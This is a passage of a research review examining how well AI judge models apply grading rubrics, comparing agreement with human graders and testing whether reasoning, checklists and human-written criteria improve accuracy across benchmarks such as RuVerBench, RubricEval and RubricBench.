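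Judge models can misapply a rubric that people apply consistently. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 224 handwritten answers from high-school mathematics exams, each graded step by step. When a second person regraded 50 of them with the same rubric, the two totals matched exactly in 82 percent of cases and never differed by two points or more. None of the four judge models matched the expert total more than 38 percent of the time, and even the best was off by at least two points on 26 percent of answers. When one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, made large errors, the most common cause was giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Since people agreed closely when using the rubric, its wording can't be the main problem.

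### Dropping and rewording disputed criteria

RuVerBench's high agreement is partly a result of selection. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences, relied on missing information or combined several conditions, such as a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information when no date was specified. They removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Even if the labellers had disagreed on all of those, overall agreement would still have been about 85 percent, so removing them had a limited effect. But the benchmark has hardly any subjective criteria, so the result is little evidence of how well graders agree on them.

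Selection can have a much larger effect on a short checklist. Suppose graders agree 99 percent of the time on whether the condolence letter names the father, 93 percent on whether it contains a specific memory, 90 percent on whether it offers practical help, and 66 percent on whether its tone is warm without being sentimental. The average agreement is 87 percent. Dropping the question about tone raises the average to 94 percent, but the graders are no better at judging tone, and the checklist no longer covers it.

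CalibratedRubric, an earlier method described in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), automatically filters out criteria on which judge models disagree. This filtering raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark, so the discarded criteria may often have been poor ones. A developer still needs to check whether they were badly written or just hard to judge.

Han and Kim tried rewording the criteria instead. Five judge models from three companies graded a sample of answers, and then one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the criteria they disagreed on most, along with an equal number of other criteria as a control. On the SummEval news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting the others had little effect. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (a difference of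 −0.007, 95 percent interval −0.037 to 0.021).

On HealthBench and a set of conversations, the rewording produced no clear gain of either kind. On all three datasets, scores were slightly closer to people's when the model had rewritten the undisputed criteria, though the differences could be due to chance. The rewording seems to have settled how the judges should read a criterion without being based on how people read it.

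### Agreement among judges and correctness

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of judges agreeing on a wrong verdict. The task was to write an investment pitch for an education company in China after 2021. The answer projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring, and the judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, praising its structure and confident figures. None noticed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. The judges were using a checklist-based rubric, so explicit criteria didn't prevent the mistake.

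The researchers then had each judge write down relevant background on the subject, list its likely biases and produce a rubric before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges agreed much less than before, but two of the three scores were more accurate.

Song and colleagues compared several versions of this procedure on answers from two models to see how much agreement comes from sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between the judges' scores averaged about 0.24. When they had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria, it rose to about 0.62. The increase of 0.38 is roughly 62 percent of 0.62, so the researchers conclude that the shared structure accounts for 62 percent of the agreement.

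One purpose of a rubric is to make judges answer the same question, and judges with different rubrics are answering different ones. The paper therefore goes too far in calling much of the agreement under a shared rubric an illusion. However, its experiment does show that such agreement isn't evidence that judges would independently see the same merits in an answer.

Song and colleagues also argue that supplying knowledge raised agreement in education and academic writing and slightly lowered it in literature, where they think taste differs. That pattern would fit the verifiability explanation, but the numbers are puzzling because overall agreement fell by 0.14 to 0.22, and they report no drop that large in any single domain. They acknowledge that the study has no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate in general. The pitch is persuasive evidence because readers can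 check the ban themselves.

### Which criteria show a real gain

The best evidence that agreement depends on the kind of criterion comes from studies that keep the graders and answers the same. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judge models with three people on questions about culture. On task quality, the most checkable of the rubrics, agreement between judges and people was 0.418, or 88 percent of the agreement among the people (0.474). On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58 and 66 percent of the agreement among the people. Xiong and colleagues' trained annotators also agreed somewhat more on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, although their agreement was fairly high on both.

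This and RuVerBench support the claim that graders agree more on criteria that name something definite to look for, such as a number, a required format or a stated fact, than on overall quality. The HealthBench results don't support extending that claim to every criterion that experts consider important. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a reliability of 0.43 among clinicians who rated answers on multi-point scales for MedHELM, another medical benchmark. HealthBench's kappa of 0.37 is no better, though the answers, graders and statistics differ.

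HealthBench, ResearchRubrics and RuVerBench don't report overall ratings by the people who graded the criteria, so they can't show whether those people agreed more on single criteria than on overall quality. InFoBench comes closest. Its experts graded the same answers overall and with a set of questions, and they agreed more about which model was better when they used the questions. But most of the questions are easy to check, and the study compares two ways of reaching an overall verdict, not agreement on single criteria with agreement on overall quality. The Korean essay study doesn't settle this either, because its total was a sum of marks and not a holistic judgment.

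Han and Kim made a more direct comparison using model judges. When they presented the original rubric as a list of narrower criteria but still asked for one score, agreement fell slightly on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358). Agreement did rise with Lee and colleagues' CheckEval, which required judges to answer each question separately. Listing the criteria may therefore do little to raise agreement unless the judge has to give a verdict on each one.

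To test this directly with people, researchers could ask the same graders to choose the better of two letters and, on another day, to compare the letters on each criterion. They would sort the criteria into countable, evidenced and evaluative ones beforehand, keep the disputed ones, and report kappa for each kind and for the overall choice. If the graders agreed no more about warmth than about which letter was better, the checklist would have improved agreement only on the other criteria.

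## Does reasoning help a judge once the criteria are given?

Graders tend to agree about definite criteria, but that doesn't tell us whether a judge model has to reason in order to apply them. Finding out takes an experiment with four conditions. Suppose researchers have several hundred pairs of condolence letters and know which letter in each pair people preferred. One judge model picks the better letter in every pair four times: with no help, with reasoning, with a checklist, and with both. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and give the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with people):

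| | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 60 | 61 |
| Criteria | 66 | 73 |

Reasoning adds 1 point without the checklist and 7 points with it. What matters for the verifiability explanation is the difference between these two gains:

I = (A_both − A_criteria) − (A_reasoning − A_neither)

Each A is the judge's accuracy in one condition, so here I = 7 − 1 = 6. If I is positive, criteria make reasoning more useful, as the verifiability explanation predicts. If it is negative, criteria partly replace reasoning. If it is zero, the two are independent, and a developer can decide on each separately. I also measures how much more a checklist helps a judge that reasons than one that doesn't.

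Giving a judge a checklist could make its reasoning more or less helpful, and it isn't obvious in advance which. Without a checklist, a judge reasoning about a letter of condolence has to work out what matters in such a letter and then check whether this one has it. A checklist makes the first step unnecessary, but it may make the second more useful by giving the judge definite things to look for. On a mathematics problem, a checklist should make little difference to how much reasoning helps, because the judge already knows that the answer has to be correct, and a criterion that repeats this adds nothing.

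### What can distort the comparison

The value of I, the accuracy gain from reasoning with criteria minus the gain without them, can be negative just because criteria leave the judge little room to improve. If criteria alone raise accuracy to 95 percent, reasoning can add at most 5 more points. If reasoning adds 10 points without criteria, I is −5 or lower, however well the judge reasons with them.

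I is also much noisier than any one of the four accuracies, because the errors in all of them add up. If each condition uses a separate sample of n pairs and accuracy is near p in all four, the standard error of I is about

√(4 × p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 pairs and p = 0.75, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95 percent interval is roughly ±7.6 points and the I of 6 in the example could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 3,200 pairs. Using the same pairs in all four conditions usually narrows it too, since a pair that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. Noisy preference labels make I harder to detect because they shrink it in the same proportion as any other gain.

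Whether reasoning helps also depends on how researchers turn the judge's output into a verdict. A judge that scores letters from 1 to 10 assigns a probability to every possible score, and researchers can take either the most likely score or the average. Suppose the judge gives one letter a 100 percent chance of a 6, and another a 60 percent chance of a 6 and a 40 percent chance of a 7. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the averages are 6.0 and 6.4. If the judge reasons first, it may put all the probability on 6 for both letters, which makes the averages equal too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when researchers averaged the scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When judges picked the better of two answers directly, reasoning usually helped.

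The effect was large for one judge in that paper, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. When it picked between two answers, removing reasoning lowered its result on a benchmark of conversations from 75.4 to 33.4, but it reached 81.6 without reasoning when it scored each answer separately. A study that changed both the form of the verdict and the criteria could easily mistake this effect for an effect of the criteria.

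Finally, the labels have to record people's overall preferences. Much of the research on rubrics instead uses labels for single criteria, such as whether a letter mentions a specific memory. A judge needs the criterion to answer that question, so those studies have no condition without criteria. They can measure how much reasoning helps a judge that has criteria, but not whether it helps more than it does without them.

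### Three cells out of four

No published study seems to report figures for all four conditions with one judge on a subjective task. Jayarao and colleagues came close. They ran Qwen3 judges on RewardBench with neither help, with a rubric and with reasoning, but do not report the combination. Their other results still show how high the missing figure would have to be for I to be positive, which is A_criteria + A_reasoning − A_neither:

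| Judge and category | Neither | Rubric only | Reasoning only | I is positive if both together exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chat | 86.5 | 87.3 | 93.0 | 94 |
| 1.7B, Chat Hard | 46.6 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 63 |
| 1.7B, Safety | 71.6 | 84.5 | 71.7 | 85 |
| 1.7B, Mathematics and code | 65.8 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 85 |
| 4B, Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 94 |
| 4B, Chat Hard | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 88 |
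| 4B, Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 99 |
| 4B, Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 | 98 |

The larger judge already scores close to the maximum on safety and on mathematics and code, so we would learn little from the missing figures there. The smaller judge has more to gain on safety, where reasoning alone added 0.1 points and the rubric alone added almost 13, leaving about 15 still to gain. If reasoning didn't help because the judge didn't know what to check, it should start to help once the judge has the rubric. Testing the two together would be easy, since the model is tiny and the labels already exist.

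Rubrics and reasoning also helped on different tasks. Rubrics helped most on safety, where the judge has to know what counts as a good refusal. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where rubrics made almost no difference because a judge told to look for correct steps still has to work through the calculation. On Chat Hard, the 4-billion-parameter judge gained from both.

The safety rubrics give away too much of the answer to be a fair test, though. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, and the one for dangerous requests begins, "the correct behavior is to refuse dangerous requests". The judge then only has to spot which reply refuses. Outside a benchmark, prompts aren't sorted in advance, and deciding which ones call for a refusal is much of the judge's work. One of the Chat Hard rubrics similarly warns that answers may be eloquent but wrong.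 These hints probably raise the scores with a rubric, which leaves less room for reasoning to improve them.

The rubric also caused some formatting errors. On mathematics and code, the smallest judge (0.6 billion parameters) failed to give its verdict in the required format for 16 percent of pairs with the rubric and 7 percent without it. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 3.4 and 0.7 percent, so the small gain measured for it on these tasks may slightly understate the rubric's benefit.

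### Two reports on the combination

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, written reasoning brings diminishing returns when the judge has detailed criteria. This suggests that reasoning helped those judges less with the criteria than without them. But the paper's two benchmarks aren't confined to matters of taste. BiGGen Bench includes mathematics, and the other benchmark tests whether judges fall for superficial features of an answer.

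The paper also recommends giving the judge a reference answer and descriptions of what earns each score. A reference answer can turn a difficult check into a simple comparison, so a study meant to isolate the effect of criteria would have to leave it out.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, report a more favourable result for combining a rubric with reasoning. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge film plots, solutions to practical problems and introductions to research papers. The prompts they tried included a plain question, a rubric covering several aspects of the work, a request to analyse strengths and weaknesses before scoring, and the rubric and analysis together. They say the combination worked best but don't give results for each prompt, so the interaction term *I* could still have either sign. At 67 percent, reasoning and the checklist together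 would still be the best condition in the invented example, even though *I* would be zero.

Even with the best prompt, four judges were right on only 52 to 57 percent of 60 film-plot examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. Two of the judges, o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did no better than the other two. The sample is small, so differences of a few points mean little.

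Noisy labels probably aren't the main reason for the judge's low accuracy. The researchers labelled human plots as creative and language models' plots as uncreative, and annotators who were shown 100 pairs preferred the human plot in 88. The cutoff may be part of the problem. In a larger test, Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only 3 of the 300 plots passed. Yet in their main results, Claude gave the human plots an average of 2.69 and the models' plots 2.02. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about three times in four. The judge's scores separated the two groups better than its accuracy suggests, though not as well as people did.

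### RubricEval and reasoning about single criteria

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, switched reasoning on and off for judges that had explicit criteria. Their benchmark has 3,486 items, each consisting of an instruction, a model's response and one yes/no criterion. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, including the harder half of InFoBench, and people wrote or checked all of them. Some are easy to verify, such as whether every sentence is in the future tense. Others are more subjective, such as whether a response sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl.

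The researchers used two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1, on a sample of the items. The judge either gave its verdict directly or explained its reasons first, and it judged either one criterion per call or the whole list. These are the balanced accuracies:

| | Qwen2.5-32B, off → on | GPT-4.1, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 68.95 → 77.38 | 75.47 → 82.17 |
| Whole list in one call | 60.95 → 69.90 | 63.40 → 70.44 |

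Reasoning added 8.4 and 6.7 points when the judge took one criterion at a time, and 9.0 and 7.0 when it judged the whole list at once. Zhang and colleagues found similar gains of 4.5 to 8.4 points for judges without criteria, although the tasks and judges were different. Reasoning can therefore still help a judge that has explicit criteria.

Splitting the list into separate calls didn't make reasoning more useful either. The gain from reasoning was 0.5 points smaller for Qwen and 0.3 points smaller for GPT-4.1 than with the whole list. The gain also varied widely between kinds of instruction. For GPT-4.1, reasoning about instructions in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) added 2.6 points with separate calls and 11.2 with the whole list. In conversations of several turns, it added 8.9 points with separate calls and 1.8 with the whole list. Pan and colleagues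 don't explain this reversal, and some of it could be noise because the results cover only a sample of the items in each category.

Judging each criterion in a separate call helped at least as much as reasoning did. GPT-4.1 was 5 points more accurate with separate calls and no reasoning than with reasoning over the whole list. For Qwen, these two options were about equally accurate. Pan and colleagues note that, to save money, some benchmarks and training-reward methods have the judge grade the whole list without reasoning, which was the least accurate option for both models.

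Different judges also gave more similar scores when they reasoned and checked each requirement in a separate call. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and a large Qwen3 model graded the same responses on a Chinese benchmark. When judging the whole list at once without reasoning, GPT-5.1 found that the responses met 55 percent of the requirements, while GPT-4o found that they met 80 percent. With reasoning and separate calls, the three judges' scores were between 62 and 74 percent.

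### How RubricEval's labels favour reasoning

Language models produced RubricEval's labels. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3.2 first graded each response against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four judges then graded the disputed criteria again, one at a time, and explained their reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item went into the Easy subset. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed form the Hard subset, and the researchers discarded the others.

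This makes GPT-4.1's results on the Easy subset partly circular. Every Easy label is the verdict GPT-4.1 gave after explaining its reasons, so it should mostly repeat those verdicts when it explains its reasons again in the experiment. Its accuracy with separate calls does rise from 86.5 to 95.7 percent when it reasons, but that is weak evidence that reasoning makes GPT-4.1 more accurate.

Qwen2.5-32B took no part in the labelling, so its results are better evidence. With separate calls, reasoning raised its accuracy from 79.7 to 88.0 percent on the Easy subset and from 51.0 percent, about chance, to 62.8 percent on the Hard one. The test may still be partly circular, because all the labels came from models that had reasoned, and judges that reason may share some of those models' mistakes. When two people checked 160 labels, their agreed verdicts matched 85 percent of them (a kappa of 0.70).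 That leaves enough wrong labels to account for part of an 8-point gain.

### Which criteria reasoning models judge better

If reasoning helps because it lets a judge check a response against a criterion, it should help more with a word limit than with tone. Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into types and reported four judges' accuracy on each. Two are reasoning models (o3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B) and two are not (GPT-4o and the version of Qwen3-235B without extended thinking). All four gave reasons before their verdicts in this part of the study, so the comparison is between short explanations and trained, extended reasoning.

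| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Lead of o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | Lead of GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 67.0 | 87.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 87.5 | 9.9 |
| Content | 72.2 | 81.0 | 8.8 | 76.9 | 86.1 | 9.2 |
| Quality | 70.8 | 76.6 | 5.8 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 8.9 |
| Style | 74.7 | 78.5 | 3.8 | 79.2 | 86.6 | 7.4 |
| Tone (part of style) | 79.0 | 79.0 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 7.6 |
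| Language (part of style) | 70.2 | 83.9 | 13.7 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 13.6 |

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3-mini fits the verifiability explanation well. The reasoning model, o3-mini, leads by 20 points on form, which covers quantities, formats and the order of items, but by only 4 on style. Within style, it leads by almost 14 points on language, where a judge can check the tense of each sentence, and has no lead on tone.

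The other pair of judges gives much weaker support. GPT-OSS-120B leads Qwen3-235B by 10 points on form and 7 on style overall, with a similar lead on tone. Its largest leads are still on definite matters, such as language and the order of items (nearly 15 points), but reasoning seems to help with tone too. Much of the 20-point gap on form may just reflect a weakness of GPT-4o, which got the order of items right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning.

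The two judges in each pair differ in size and training as well as in reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Hard labels could also inflate o3-mini's score if it makes the same mistakes as o3, a related model that helped set them. A comparison of one model with reasoning on and off, with results reported by type, would remove the differences in size and training.

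### Subjective verdicts under written guidelines

RubricEval mostly tests instruction following. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on four yes/no tasks from Netflix's recommendation system that are closer to matters of opinion. The judge decides whether a user's query breaks the company's guidelines on sensitive topics, whether a generated reply follows them, whether a text reply answers the query well, and whether a suggested title answers it well. Human annotators set the labels using internal documents that list positive and negative cases for each task.

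These are the macro F1 scores without reasoning and with an explicit request to reason first. The "frontier model" is a general-purpose commercial model that the paper doesn't name.

| Task | Frontier model | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive queries | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.748 → 0.805 | 0.707 → 0.724 |
| Sensitive replies | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.561 → 0.520 | 0.555 → 0.646 |
| Quality of text replies | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.458 → 0.512 | 0.402 → 0.465 |
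| Quality of suggested titles | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.544 → 0.539 | 0.505 → 0.518 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally makes the frontier model worse, but the losses are tiny and scores vary by up to 0.01 from run to run, so the safer conclusion is that reasoning didn't help. They found a larger loss on sensitive replies when they took the majority verdict of eight samples, which scored 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. Raising the effort of a separate commercial reasoning model from low to high made it slightly worse on two tasks, slightly better on one and no different on the fourth.

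Mistral-7B improved on all four tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that Qwen and the commercial models have learned from mathematics to reason rigidly, while Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, reasons more flexibly. This is a version of the rival explanation that a judge's training determines where its reasoning helps. With only two open models, their suggestion is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that Mistral had more room to improve because it started with lower scores.

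So written guidelines alone don't guarantee that reasoning will help a strong judge. This counts against the broadest form of the verifiability explanation, that reasoning can help whenever a criterion is explicit. It doesn't count against the narrower claim about checkable criteria, because deciding whether a reply is sensitive may take as much judgment after reading the guidelines as before. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the guidelines the judges saw. Every judge scored close to chance on suggested titles. A judge that doesn't know a film can't work out by reasoning whether it suits the query.

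There is no condition without guidelines either, so these results give reasoning's gain with criteria but not I.

Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the human labels, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. On sensitive queries, its reasoning shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749. When they added a bonus for longer reasoning, given only when the verdict was correct, the reasoning grew to about 980 tokens and the score rose to 0.851. So a judge may be able to learn a more useful way of reasoning about guidelines. But the paper doesn't include a final score for a model trained to answer without reasoning, and such a model improved faster early in training. The gain could therefore come mostly from the training rather than the reasoning.

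In another experiment, the frontier model reasoned in the style of 1,500 personas. On one of the two sensitivity tasks, scores ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that style of reasoning matters greatly. But they chose the best persona by comparing its verdicts with the labels, and among 1,500 personas some would score well by luck. Still, such a wide range suggests that a judge tested "with reasoning" can perform very differently depending on how it reasons, even with the same guidelines.

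### Judges that write no reasoning at all

A decision model is a classifier that reads an answer and its criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, such as "met" or "not met". It produces no text, so it can't write out any reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges received identical wording for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine sets of human-graded work. HealthBench and the chemistry exam answers have yes/no criteria, while the other seven sets mostly use graded levels.

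Rao and Callison-Burch compared each decision model with three language models on nine sets, making 27 comparisons per decision model. In the main test, Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. For the Decider, the counts were eight and five. They repeated the comparisons with whole-rubric grading, with higher reasoning effort and with more expensive language models, and neither decision model was ever significantly worse in more than 6 of the 27. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

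Finding no significant difference between two judges doesn't show that they are equally good. In 8 of Jev's 19 comparisons without a significant difference, the data showed that the two judges were within 5 points of each other. In the other 11, the data were too uncertain to tell. Even so, if applying explicit criteria generally required written reasoning, judges that write none should have lost far more often.

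The results depended on the type of criterion, with three of Jev's four wins on the yes/no sets and all four losses on graded ones. On the chemistry answers, where each criterion asks whether the answer contains a particular point, Jev was right 81.0 percent of the time and the language models 76.1 to 79.2 percent. This is consistent with Laddha and colleagues' finding that simple matching needs little or no reasoning.

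The decision models also have advantages unrelated to reasoning. Perplexity trained the Decider on more than 600,000 examples, including human labels from HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets. The Decider was right 63.1 percent of the time on HelpSteer2, ahead of every language model, but always giving the same verdict would have scored 60.0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of the other training examples, so the Decider may have learned to imitate verdicts that another model reached by reasoning. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. A fairer test would compare one model with and without reasoning, using the same training for both modes.

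Higher reasoning effort changed little. In the main test, the language models ran at their providers' default settings, which is medium effort for the OpenAI and Google models. At high effort, they significantly beat Jev in two comparisons instead of four, and the Decider in three instead of five. All of their wins at default effort were on graded criteria, so extra effort gave them no clear advantage there. On the yes/no sets, Jev's significant wins over the language models fell from three to two and the Decider's from two to one, which hints at a small benefit from extra effort. Small shifts in accuracy can change these counts, so they are weak evidence either way. The Google model's cost roughly doubled at high effort. The experiment compares medium effort with high, and none of the language models ran without reasoning, so it can't show how much the first few hundred tokens of reasoning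 help.

When a classifier was confidently wrong, language models that reasoned before judging usually reached the same wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the language models' verdicts on Jev's 12 most confident mistakes in each of the seven graded sets. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, and 97.2 percent at high effort, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50 percent of the time. The language models also repeated the Decider's confident mistakes 86.5 percent of the time, compared with an expected 48 percent.

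Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to problems with the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items graded by several people, 62 were on items where the graders had disagreed with each other. The rubric may also leave out a convention that the human graders shared. On a set of essays by people learning English, 36 percent of the human marks were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4 percent of the marks from Jev or any of the language models. The Decider was much closer to the human marks, for reasons the researchers can't explain. They tentatively suggest that the human graders had a more generous standard in mind than the rubric's wording conveys. If so, reasoning longer about that wording would not correct the judges' standard.

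## Can models write the criteria that matter?

A judge can reason well about every criterion and still pick the wrong answer if the rubric omits the requirement that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. Often the model that applies the rubric also writes it. To test how well this works, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics that judge models write for themselves with rubrics that people wrote for the same prompts.

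### How the researchers chose the pairs and the criteria

RubricBench has 1,147 prompts, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. The pairs come from three existing benchmarks and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. The researchers thought that most of the original pairs were too easy, so they kept only those that met at least one of three conditions:

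- The prompt has several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- Judge models make at least two kinds of reasoning error when they compare the answers.

Two annotators then independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winner. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept only criteria that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria. Some criteria cover requirements the prompt doesn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

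### Seven judges with and without the human rubrics

Each judge compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. These are the percentages of pairs on which it chose the preferred answer:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
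| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. Writing their own rubrics helped all seven judges, but only DeepSeek gained more than 6.5 points. Without a rubric, two judges did worse than guessing, which can happen when many of the worse answers look more polished.

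Excluding GPT-4o mini, the judges' scores spanned 18.5 points without a rubric and only 2.8 with the human-written one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the six without a rubric and lowest with the human-written one, but the differences at the top are too small to mean much, because with 1,147 pairs the 95 percent interval around a score of 84 is about ±2 points.

Good criteria seem to replace one part of a judge's ability, which is working out what to look for. With rubrics written by people, an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B judged as well as the best commercial ones. But DeepSeek accounts for most of the 18.5 points. The other five judges were only 5.8 points apart to begin with, and the human rubrics roughly halved that spread. Applying criteria also still takes some ability, since GPT-4o mini finished 9 points below the next judge even with the human rubric.

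Even capable graders can also do badly with a poor rubric. On a random sample of 100 pairs, people chose the preferred answer 92 percent of the time with the human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83 percent with the human rubrics and 54 percent with its own. The people evidently followed Gemini's criteria even when those criteria led to the worse answer. People didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the human rubrics helped them.

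The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show that its own rubrics were much better for some kinds of prompt than for others:

| Kind of prompt | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Coding | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Science and mathematics | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek's rubrics came closest to the human ones on instruction following, where the prompt lists many of the requirements. They did not help at all on science and mathematics. Writing a useful criterion for such a question may require solving it first, and a model that gets the solution wrong will write the wrong criterion. The safety figures come from only about 80 pairs, but the gap between the human and model rubrics is very large. One prompt asked for a fetishistic description of a real singer. The human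 rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric required the details the user asked for.

### How the selection affects the results

RubricBench uses pairs chosen because judges were likely to fail on them, so its scores don't measure how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. Human and self-generated rubrics are applied to the same pairs, so this selection can't by itself create the gap between them, but it probably makes the gap larger. If pairs this hard made up a tenth of a judge's ordinary work, and the two kinds of rubric did equally well on the rest, a 26-point gap on the hard pairs would be a gap of 2.6 points overall.

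The result is also limited because removing the disputed criteria left only requirements that annotators could agree on. The rubrics' success therefore doesn't show that people can write good criteria for warmth or style. The researchers acknowledge that yes/no criteria may not capture quality in creative writing.

This result also challenges critics of rubrics. Even after the reviewer had removed the subjective criteria, most judges could use the remaining ones to pick the preferred answer more than 80 percent of the time. So on most of these pairs, the preference depended only on things that people could write down and agree on. The annotators also wrote these criteria in advance, whereas the developers whom Shankar and colleagues observed kept changing theirs as they graded.

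### More criteria, but not more reasoning

RubricBench also reports "test-time scaling" experiments and concludes that extra computation doesn't close the gap. The experiments changed the number of criteria or the number of times the model revised them, whereas elsewhere the term often means letting a model reason for longer.

Extra model-written criteria didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8 with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 percent throughout. Two rounds of revision changed each judge's accuracy by a point or less. Gemini 3 Flash did much better with human criteria, scoring 75.4 percent with two taken at random from the human rubric and 85.3 with up to eight.

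These results don't show whether a judge would do better if it reasoned longer about a given rubric, or whether a model would write better criteria if it thought longer about the prompt. RubricBench doesn't fill the missing cell of the four-cell comparison either, because no judge was run both with reasoning turned on and with it turned off. It is also unclear how much the judges reasoned when they had no rubric. The paper describes this condition as a verdict without explicit reasoning, but the prompt it prints instructs the judge to compare the answers and give thorough reasoning before the verdict.

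### What the models' rubrics got wrong

RubricBench compared the generated rubrics with the human ones, criterion by criterion, to find out why the generated ones did so badly. It tested five ways of generating criteria. TICK's checklists recovered the fewest human criteria (26 percent) and CheckEval's the most (54 percent). Depending on the method, 54 to 76 percent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

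The paper calls this second figure a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh. A generated criterion counts as a match only if it would accept and reject practically the same answers as a human one, so a sensible requirement that the annotators hadn't listed counts as a hallucination. A second person's rubric would also have failed to match in places. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt, so the researchers could have measured how many of one annotator's criteria the other also wrote, but they don't report this. Without that comparison, we can't say how far 54 percent is from what a person would achieve.

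One of the paper's cases shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks for generic Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database that works quite differently, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do this. One answer offers a partial converter but claims it handles everything. The other says full coverage is unrealistic and provides code for a limited set of queries.

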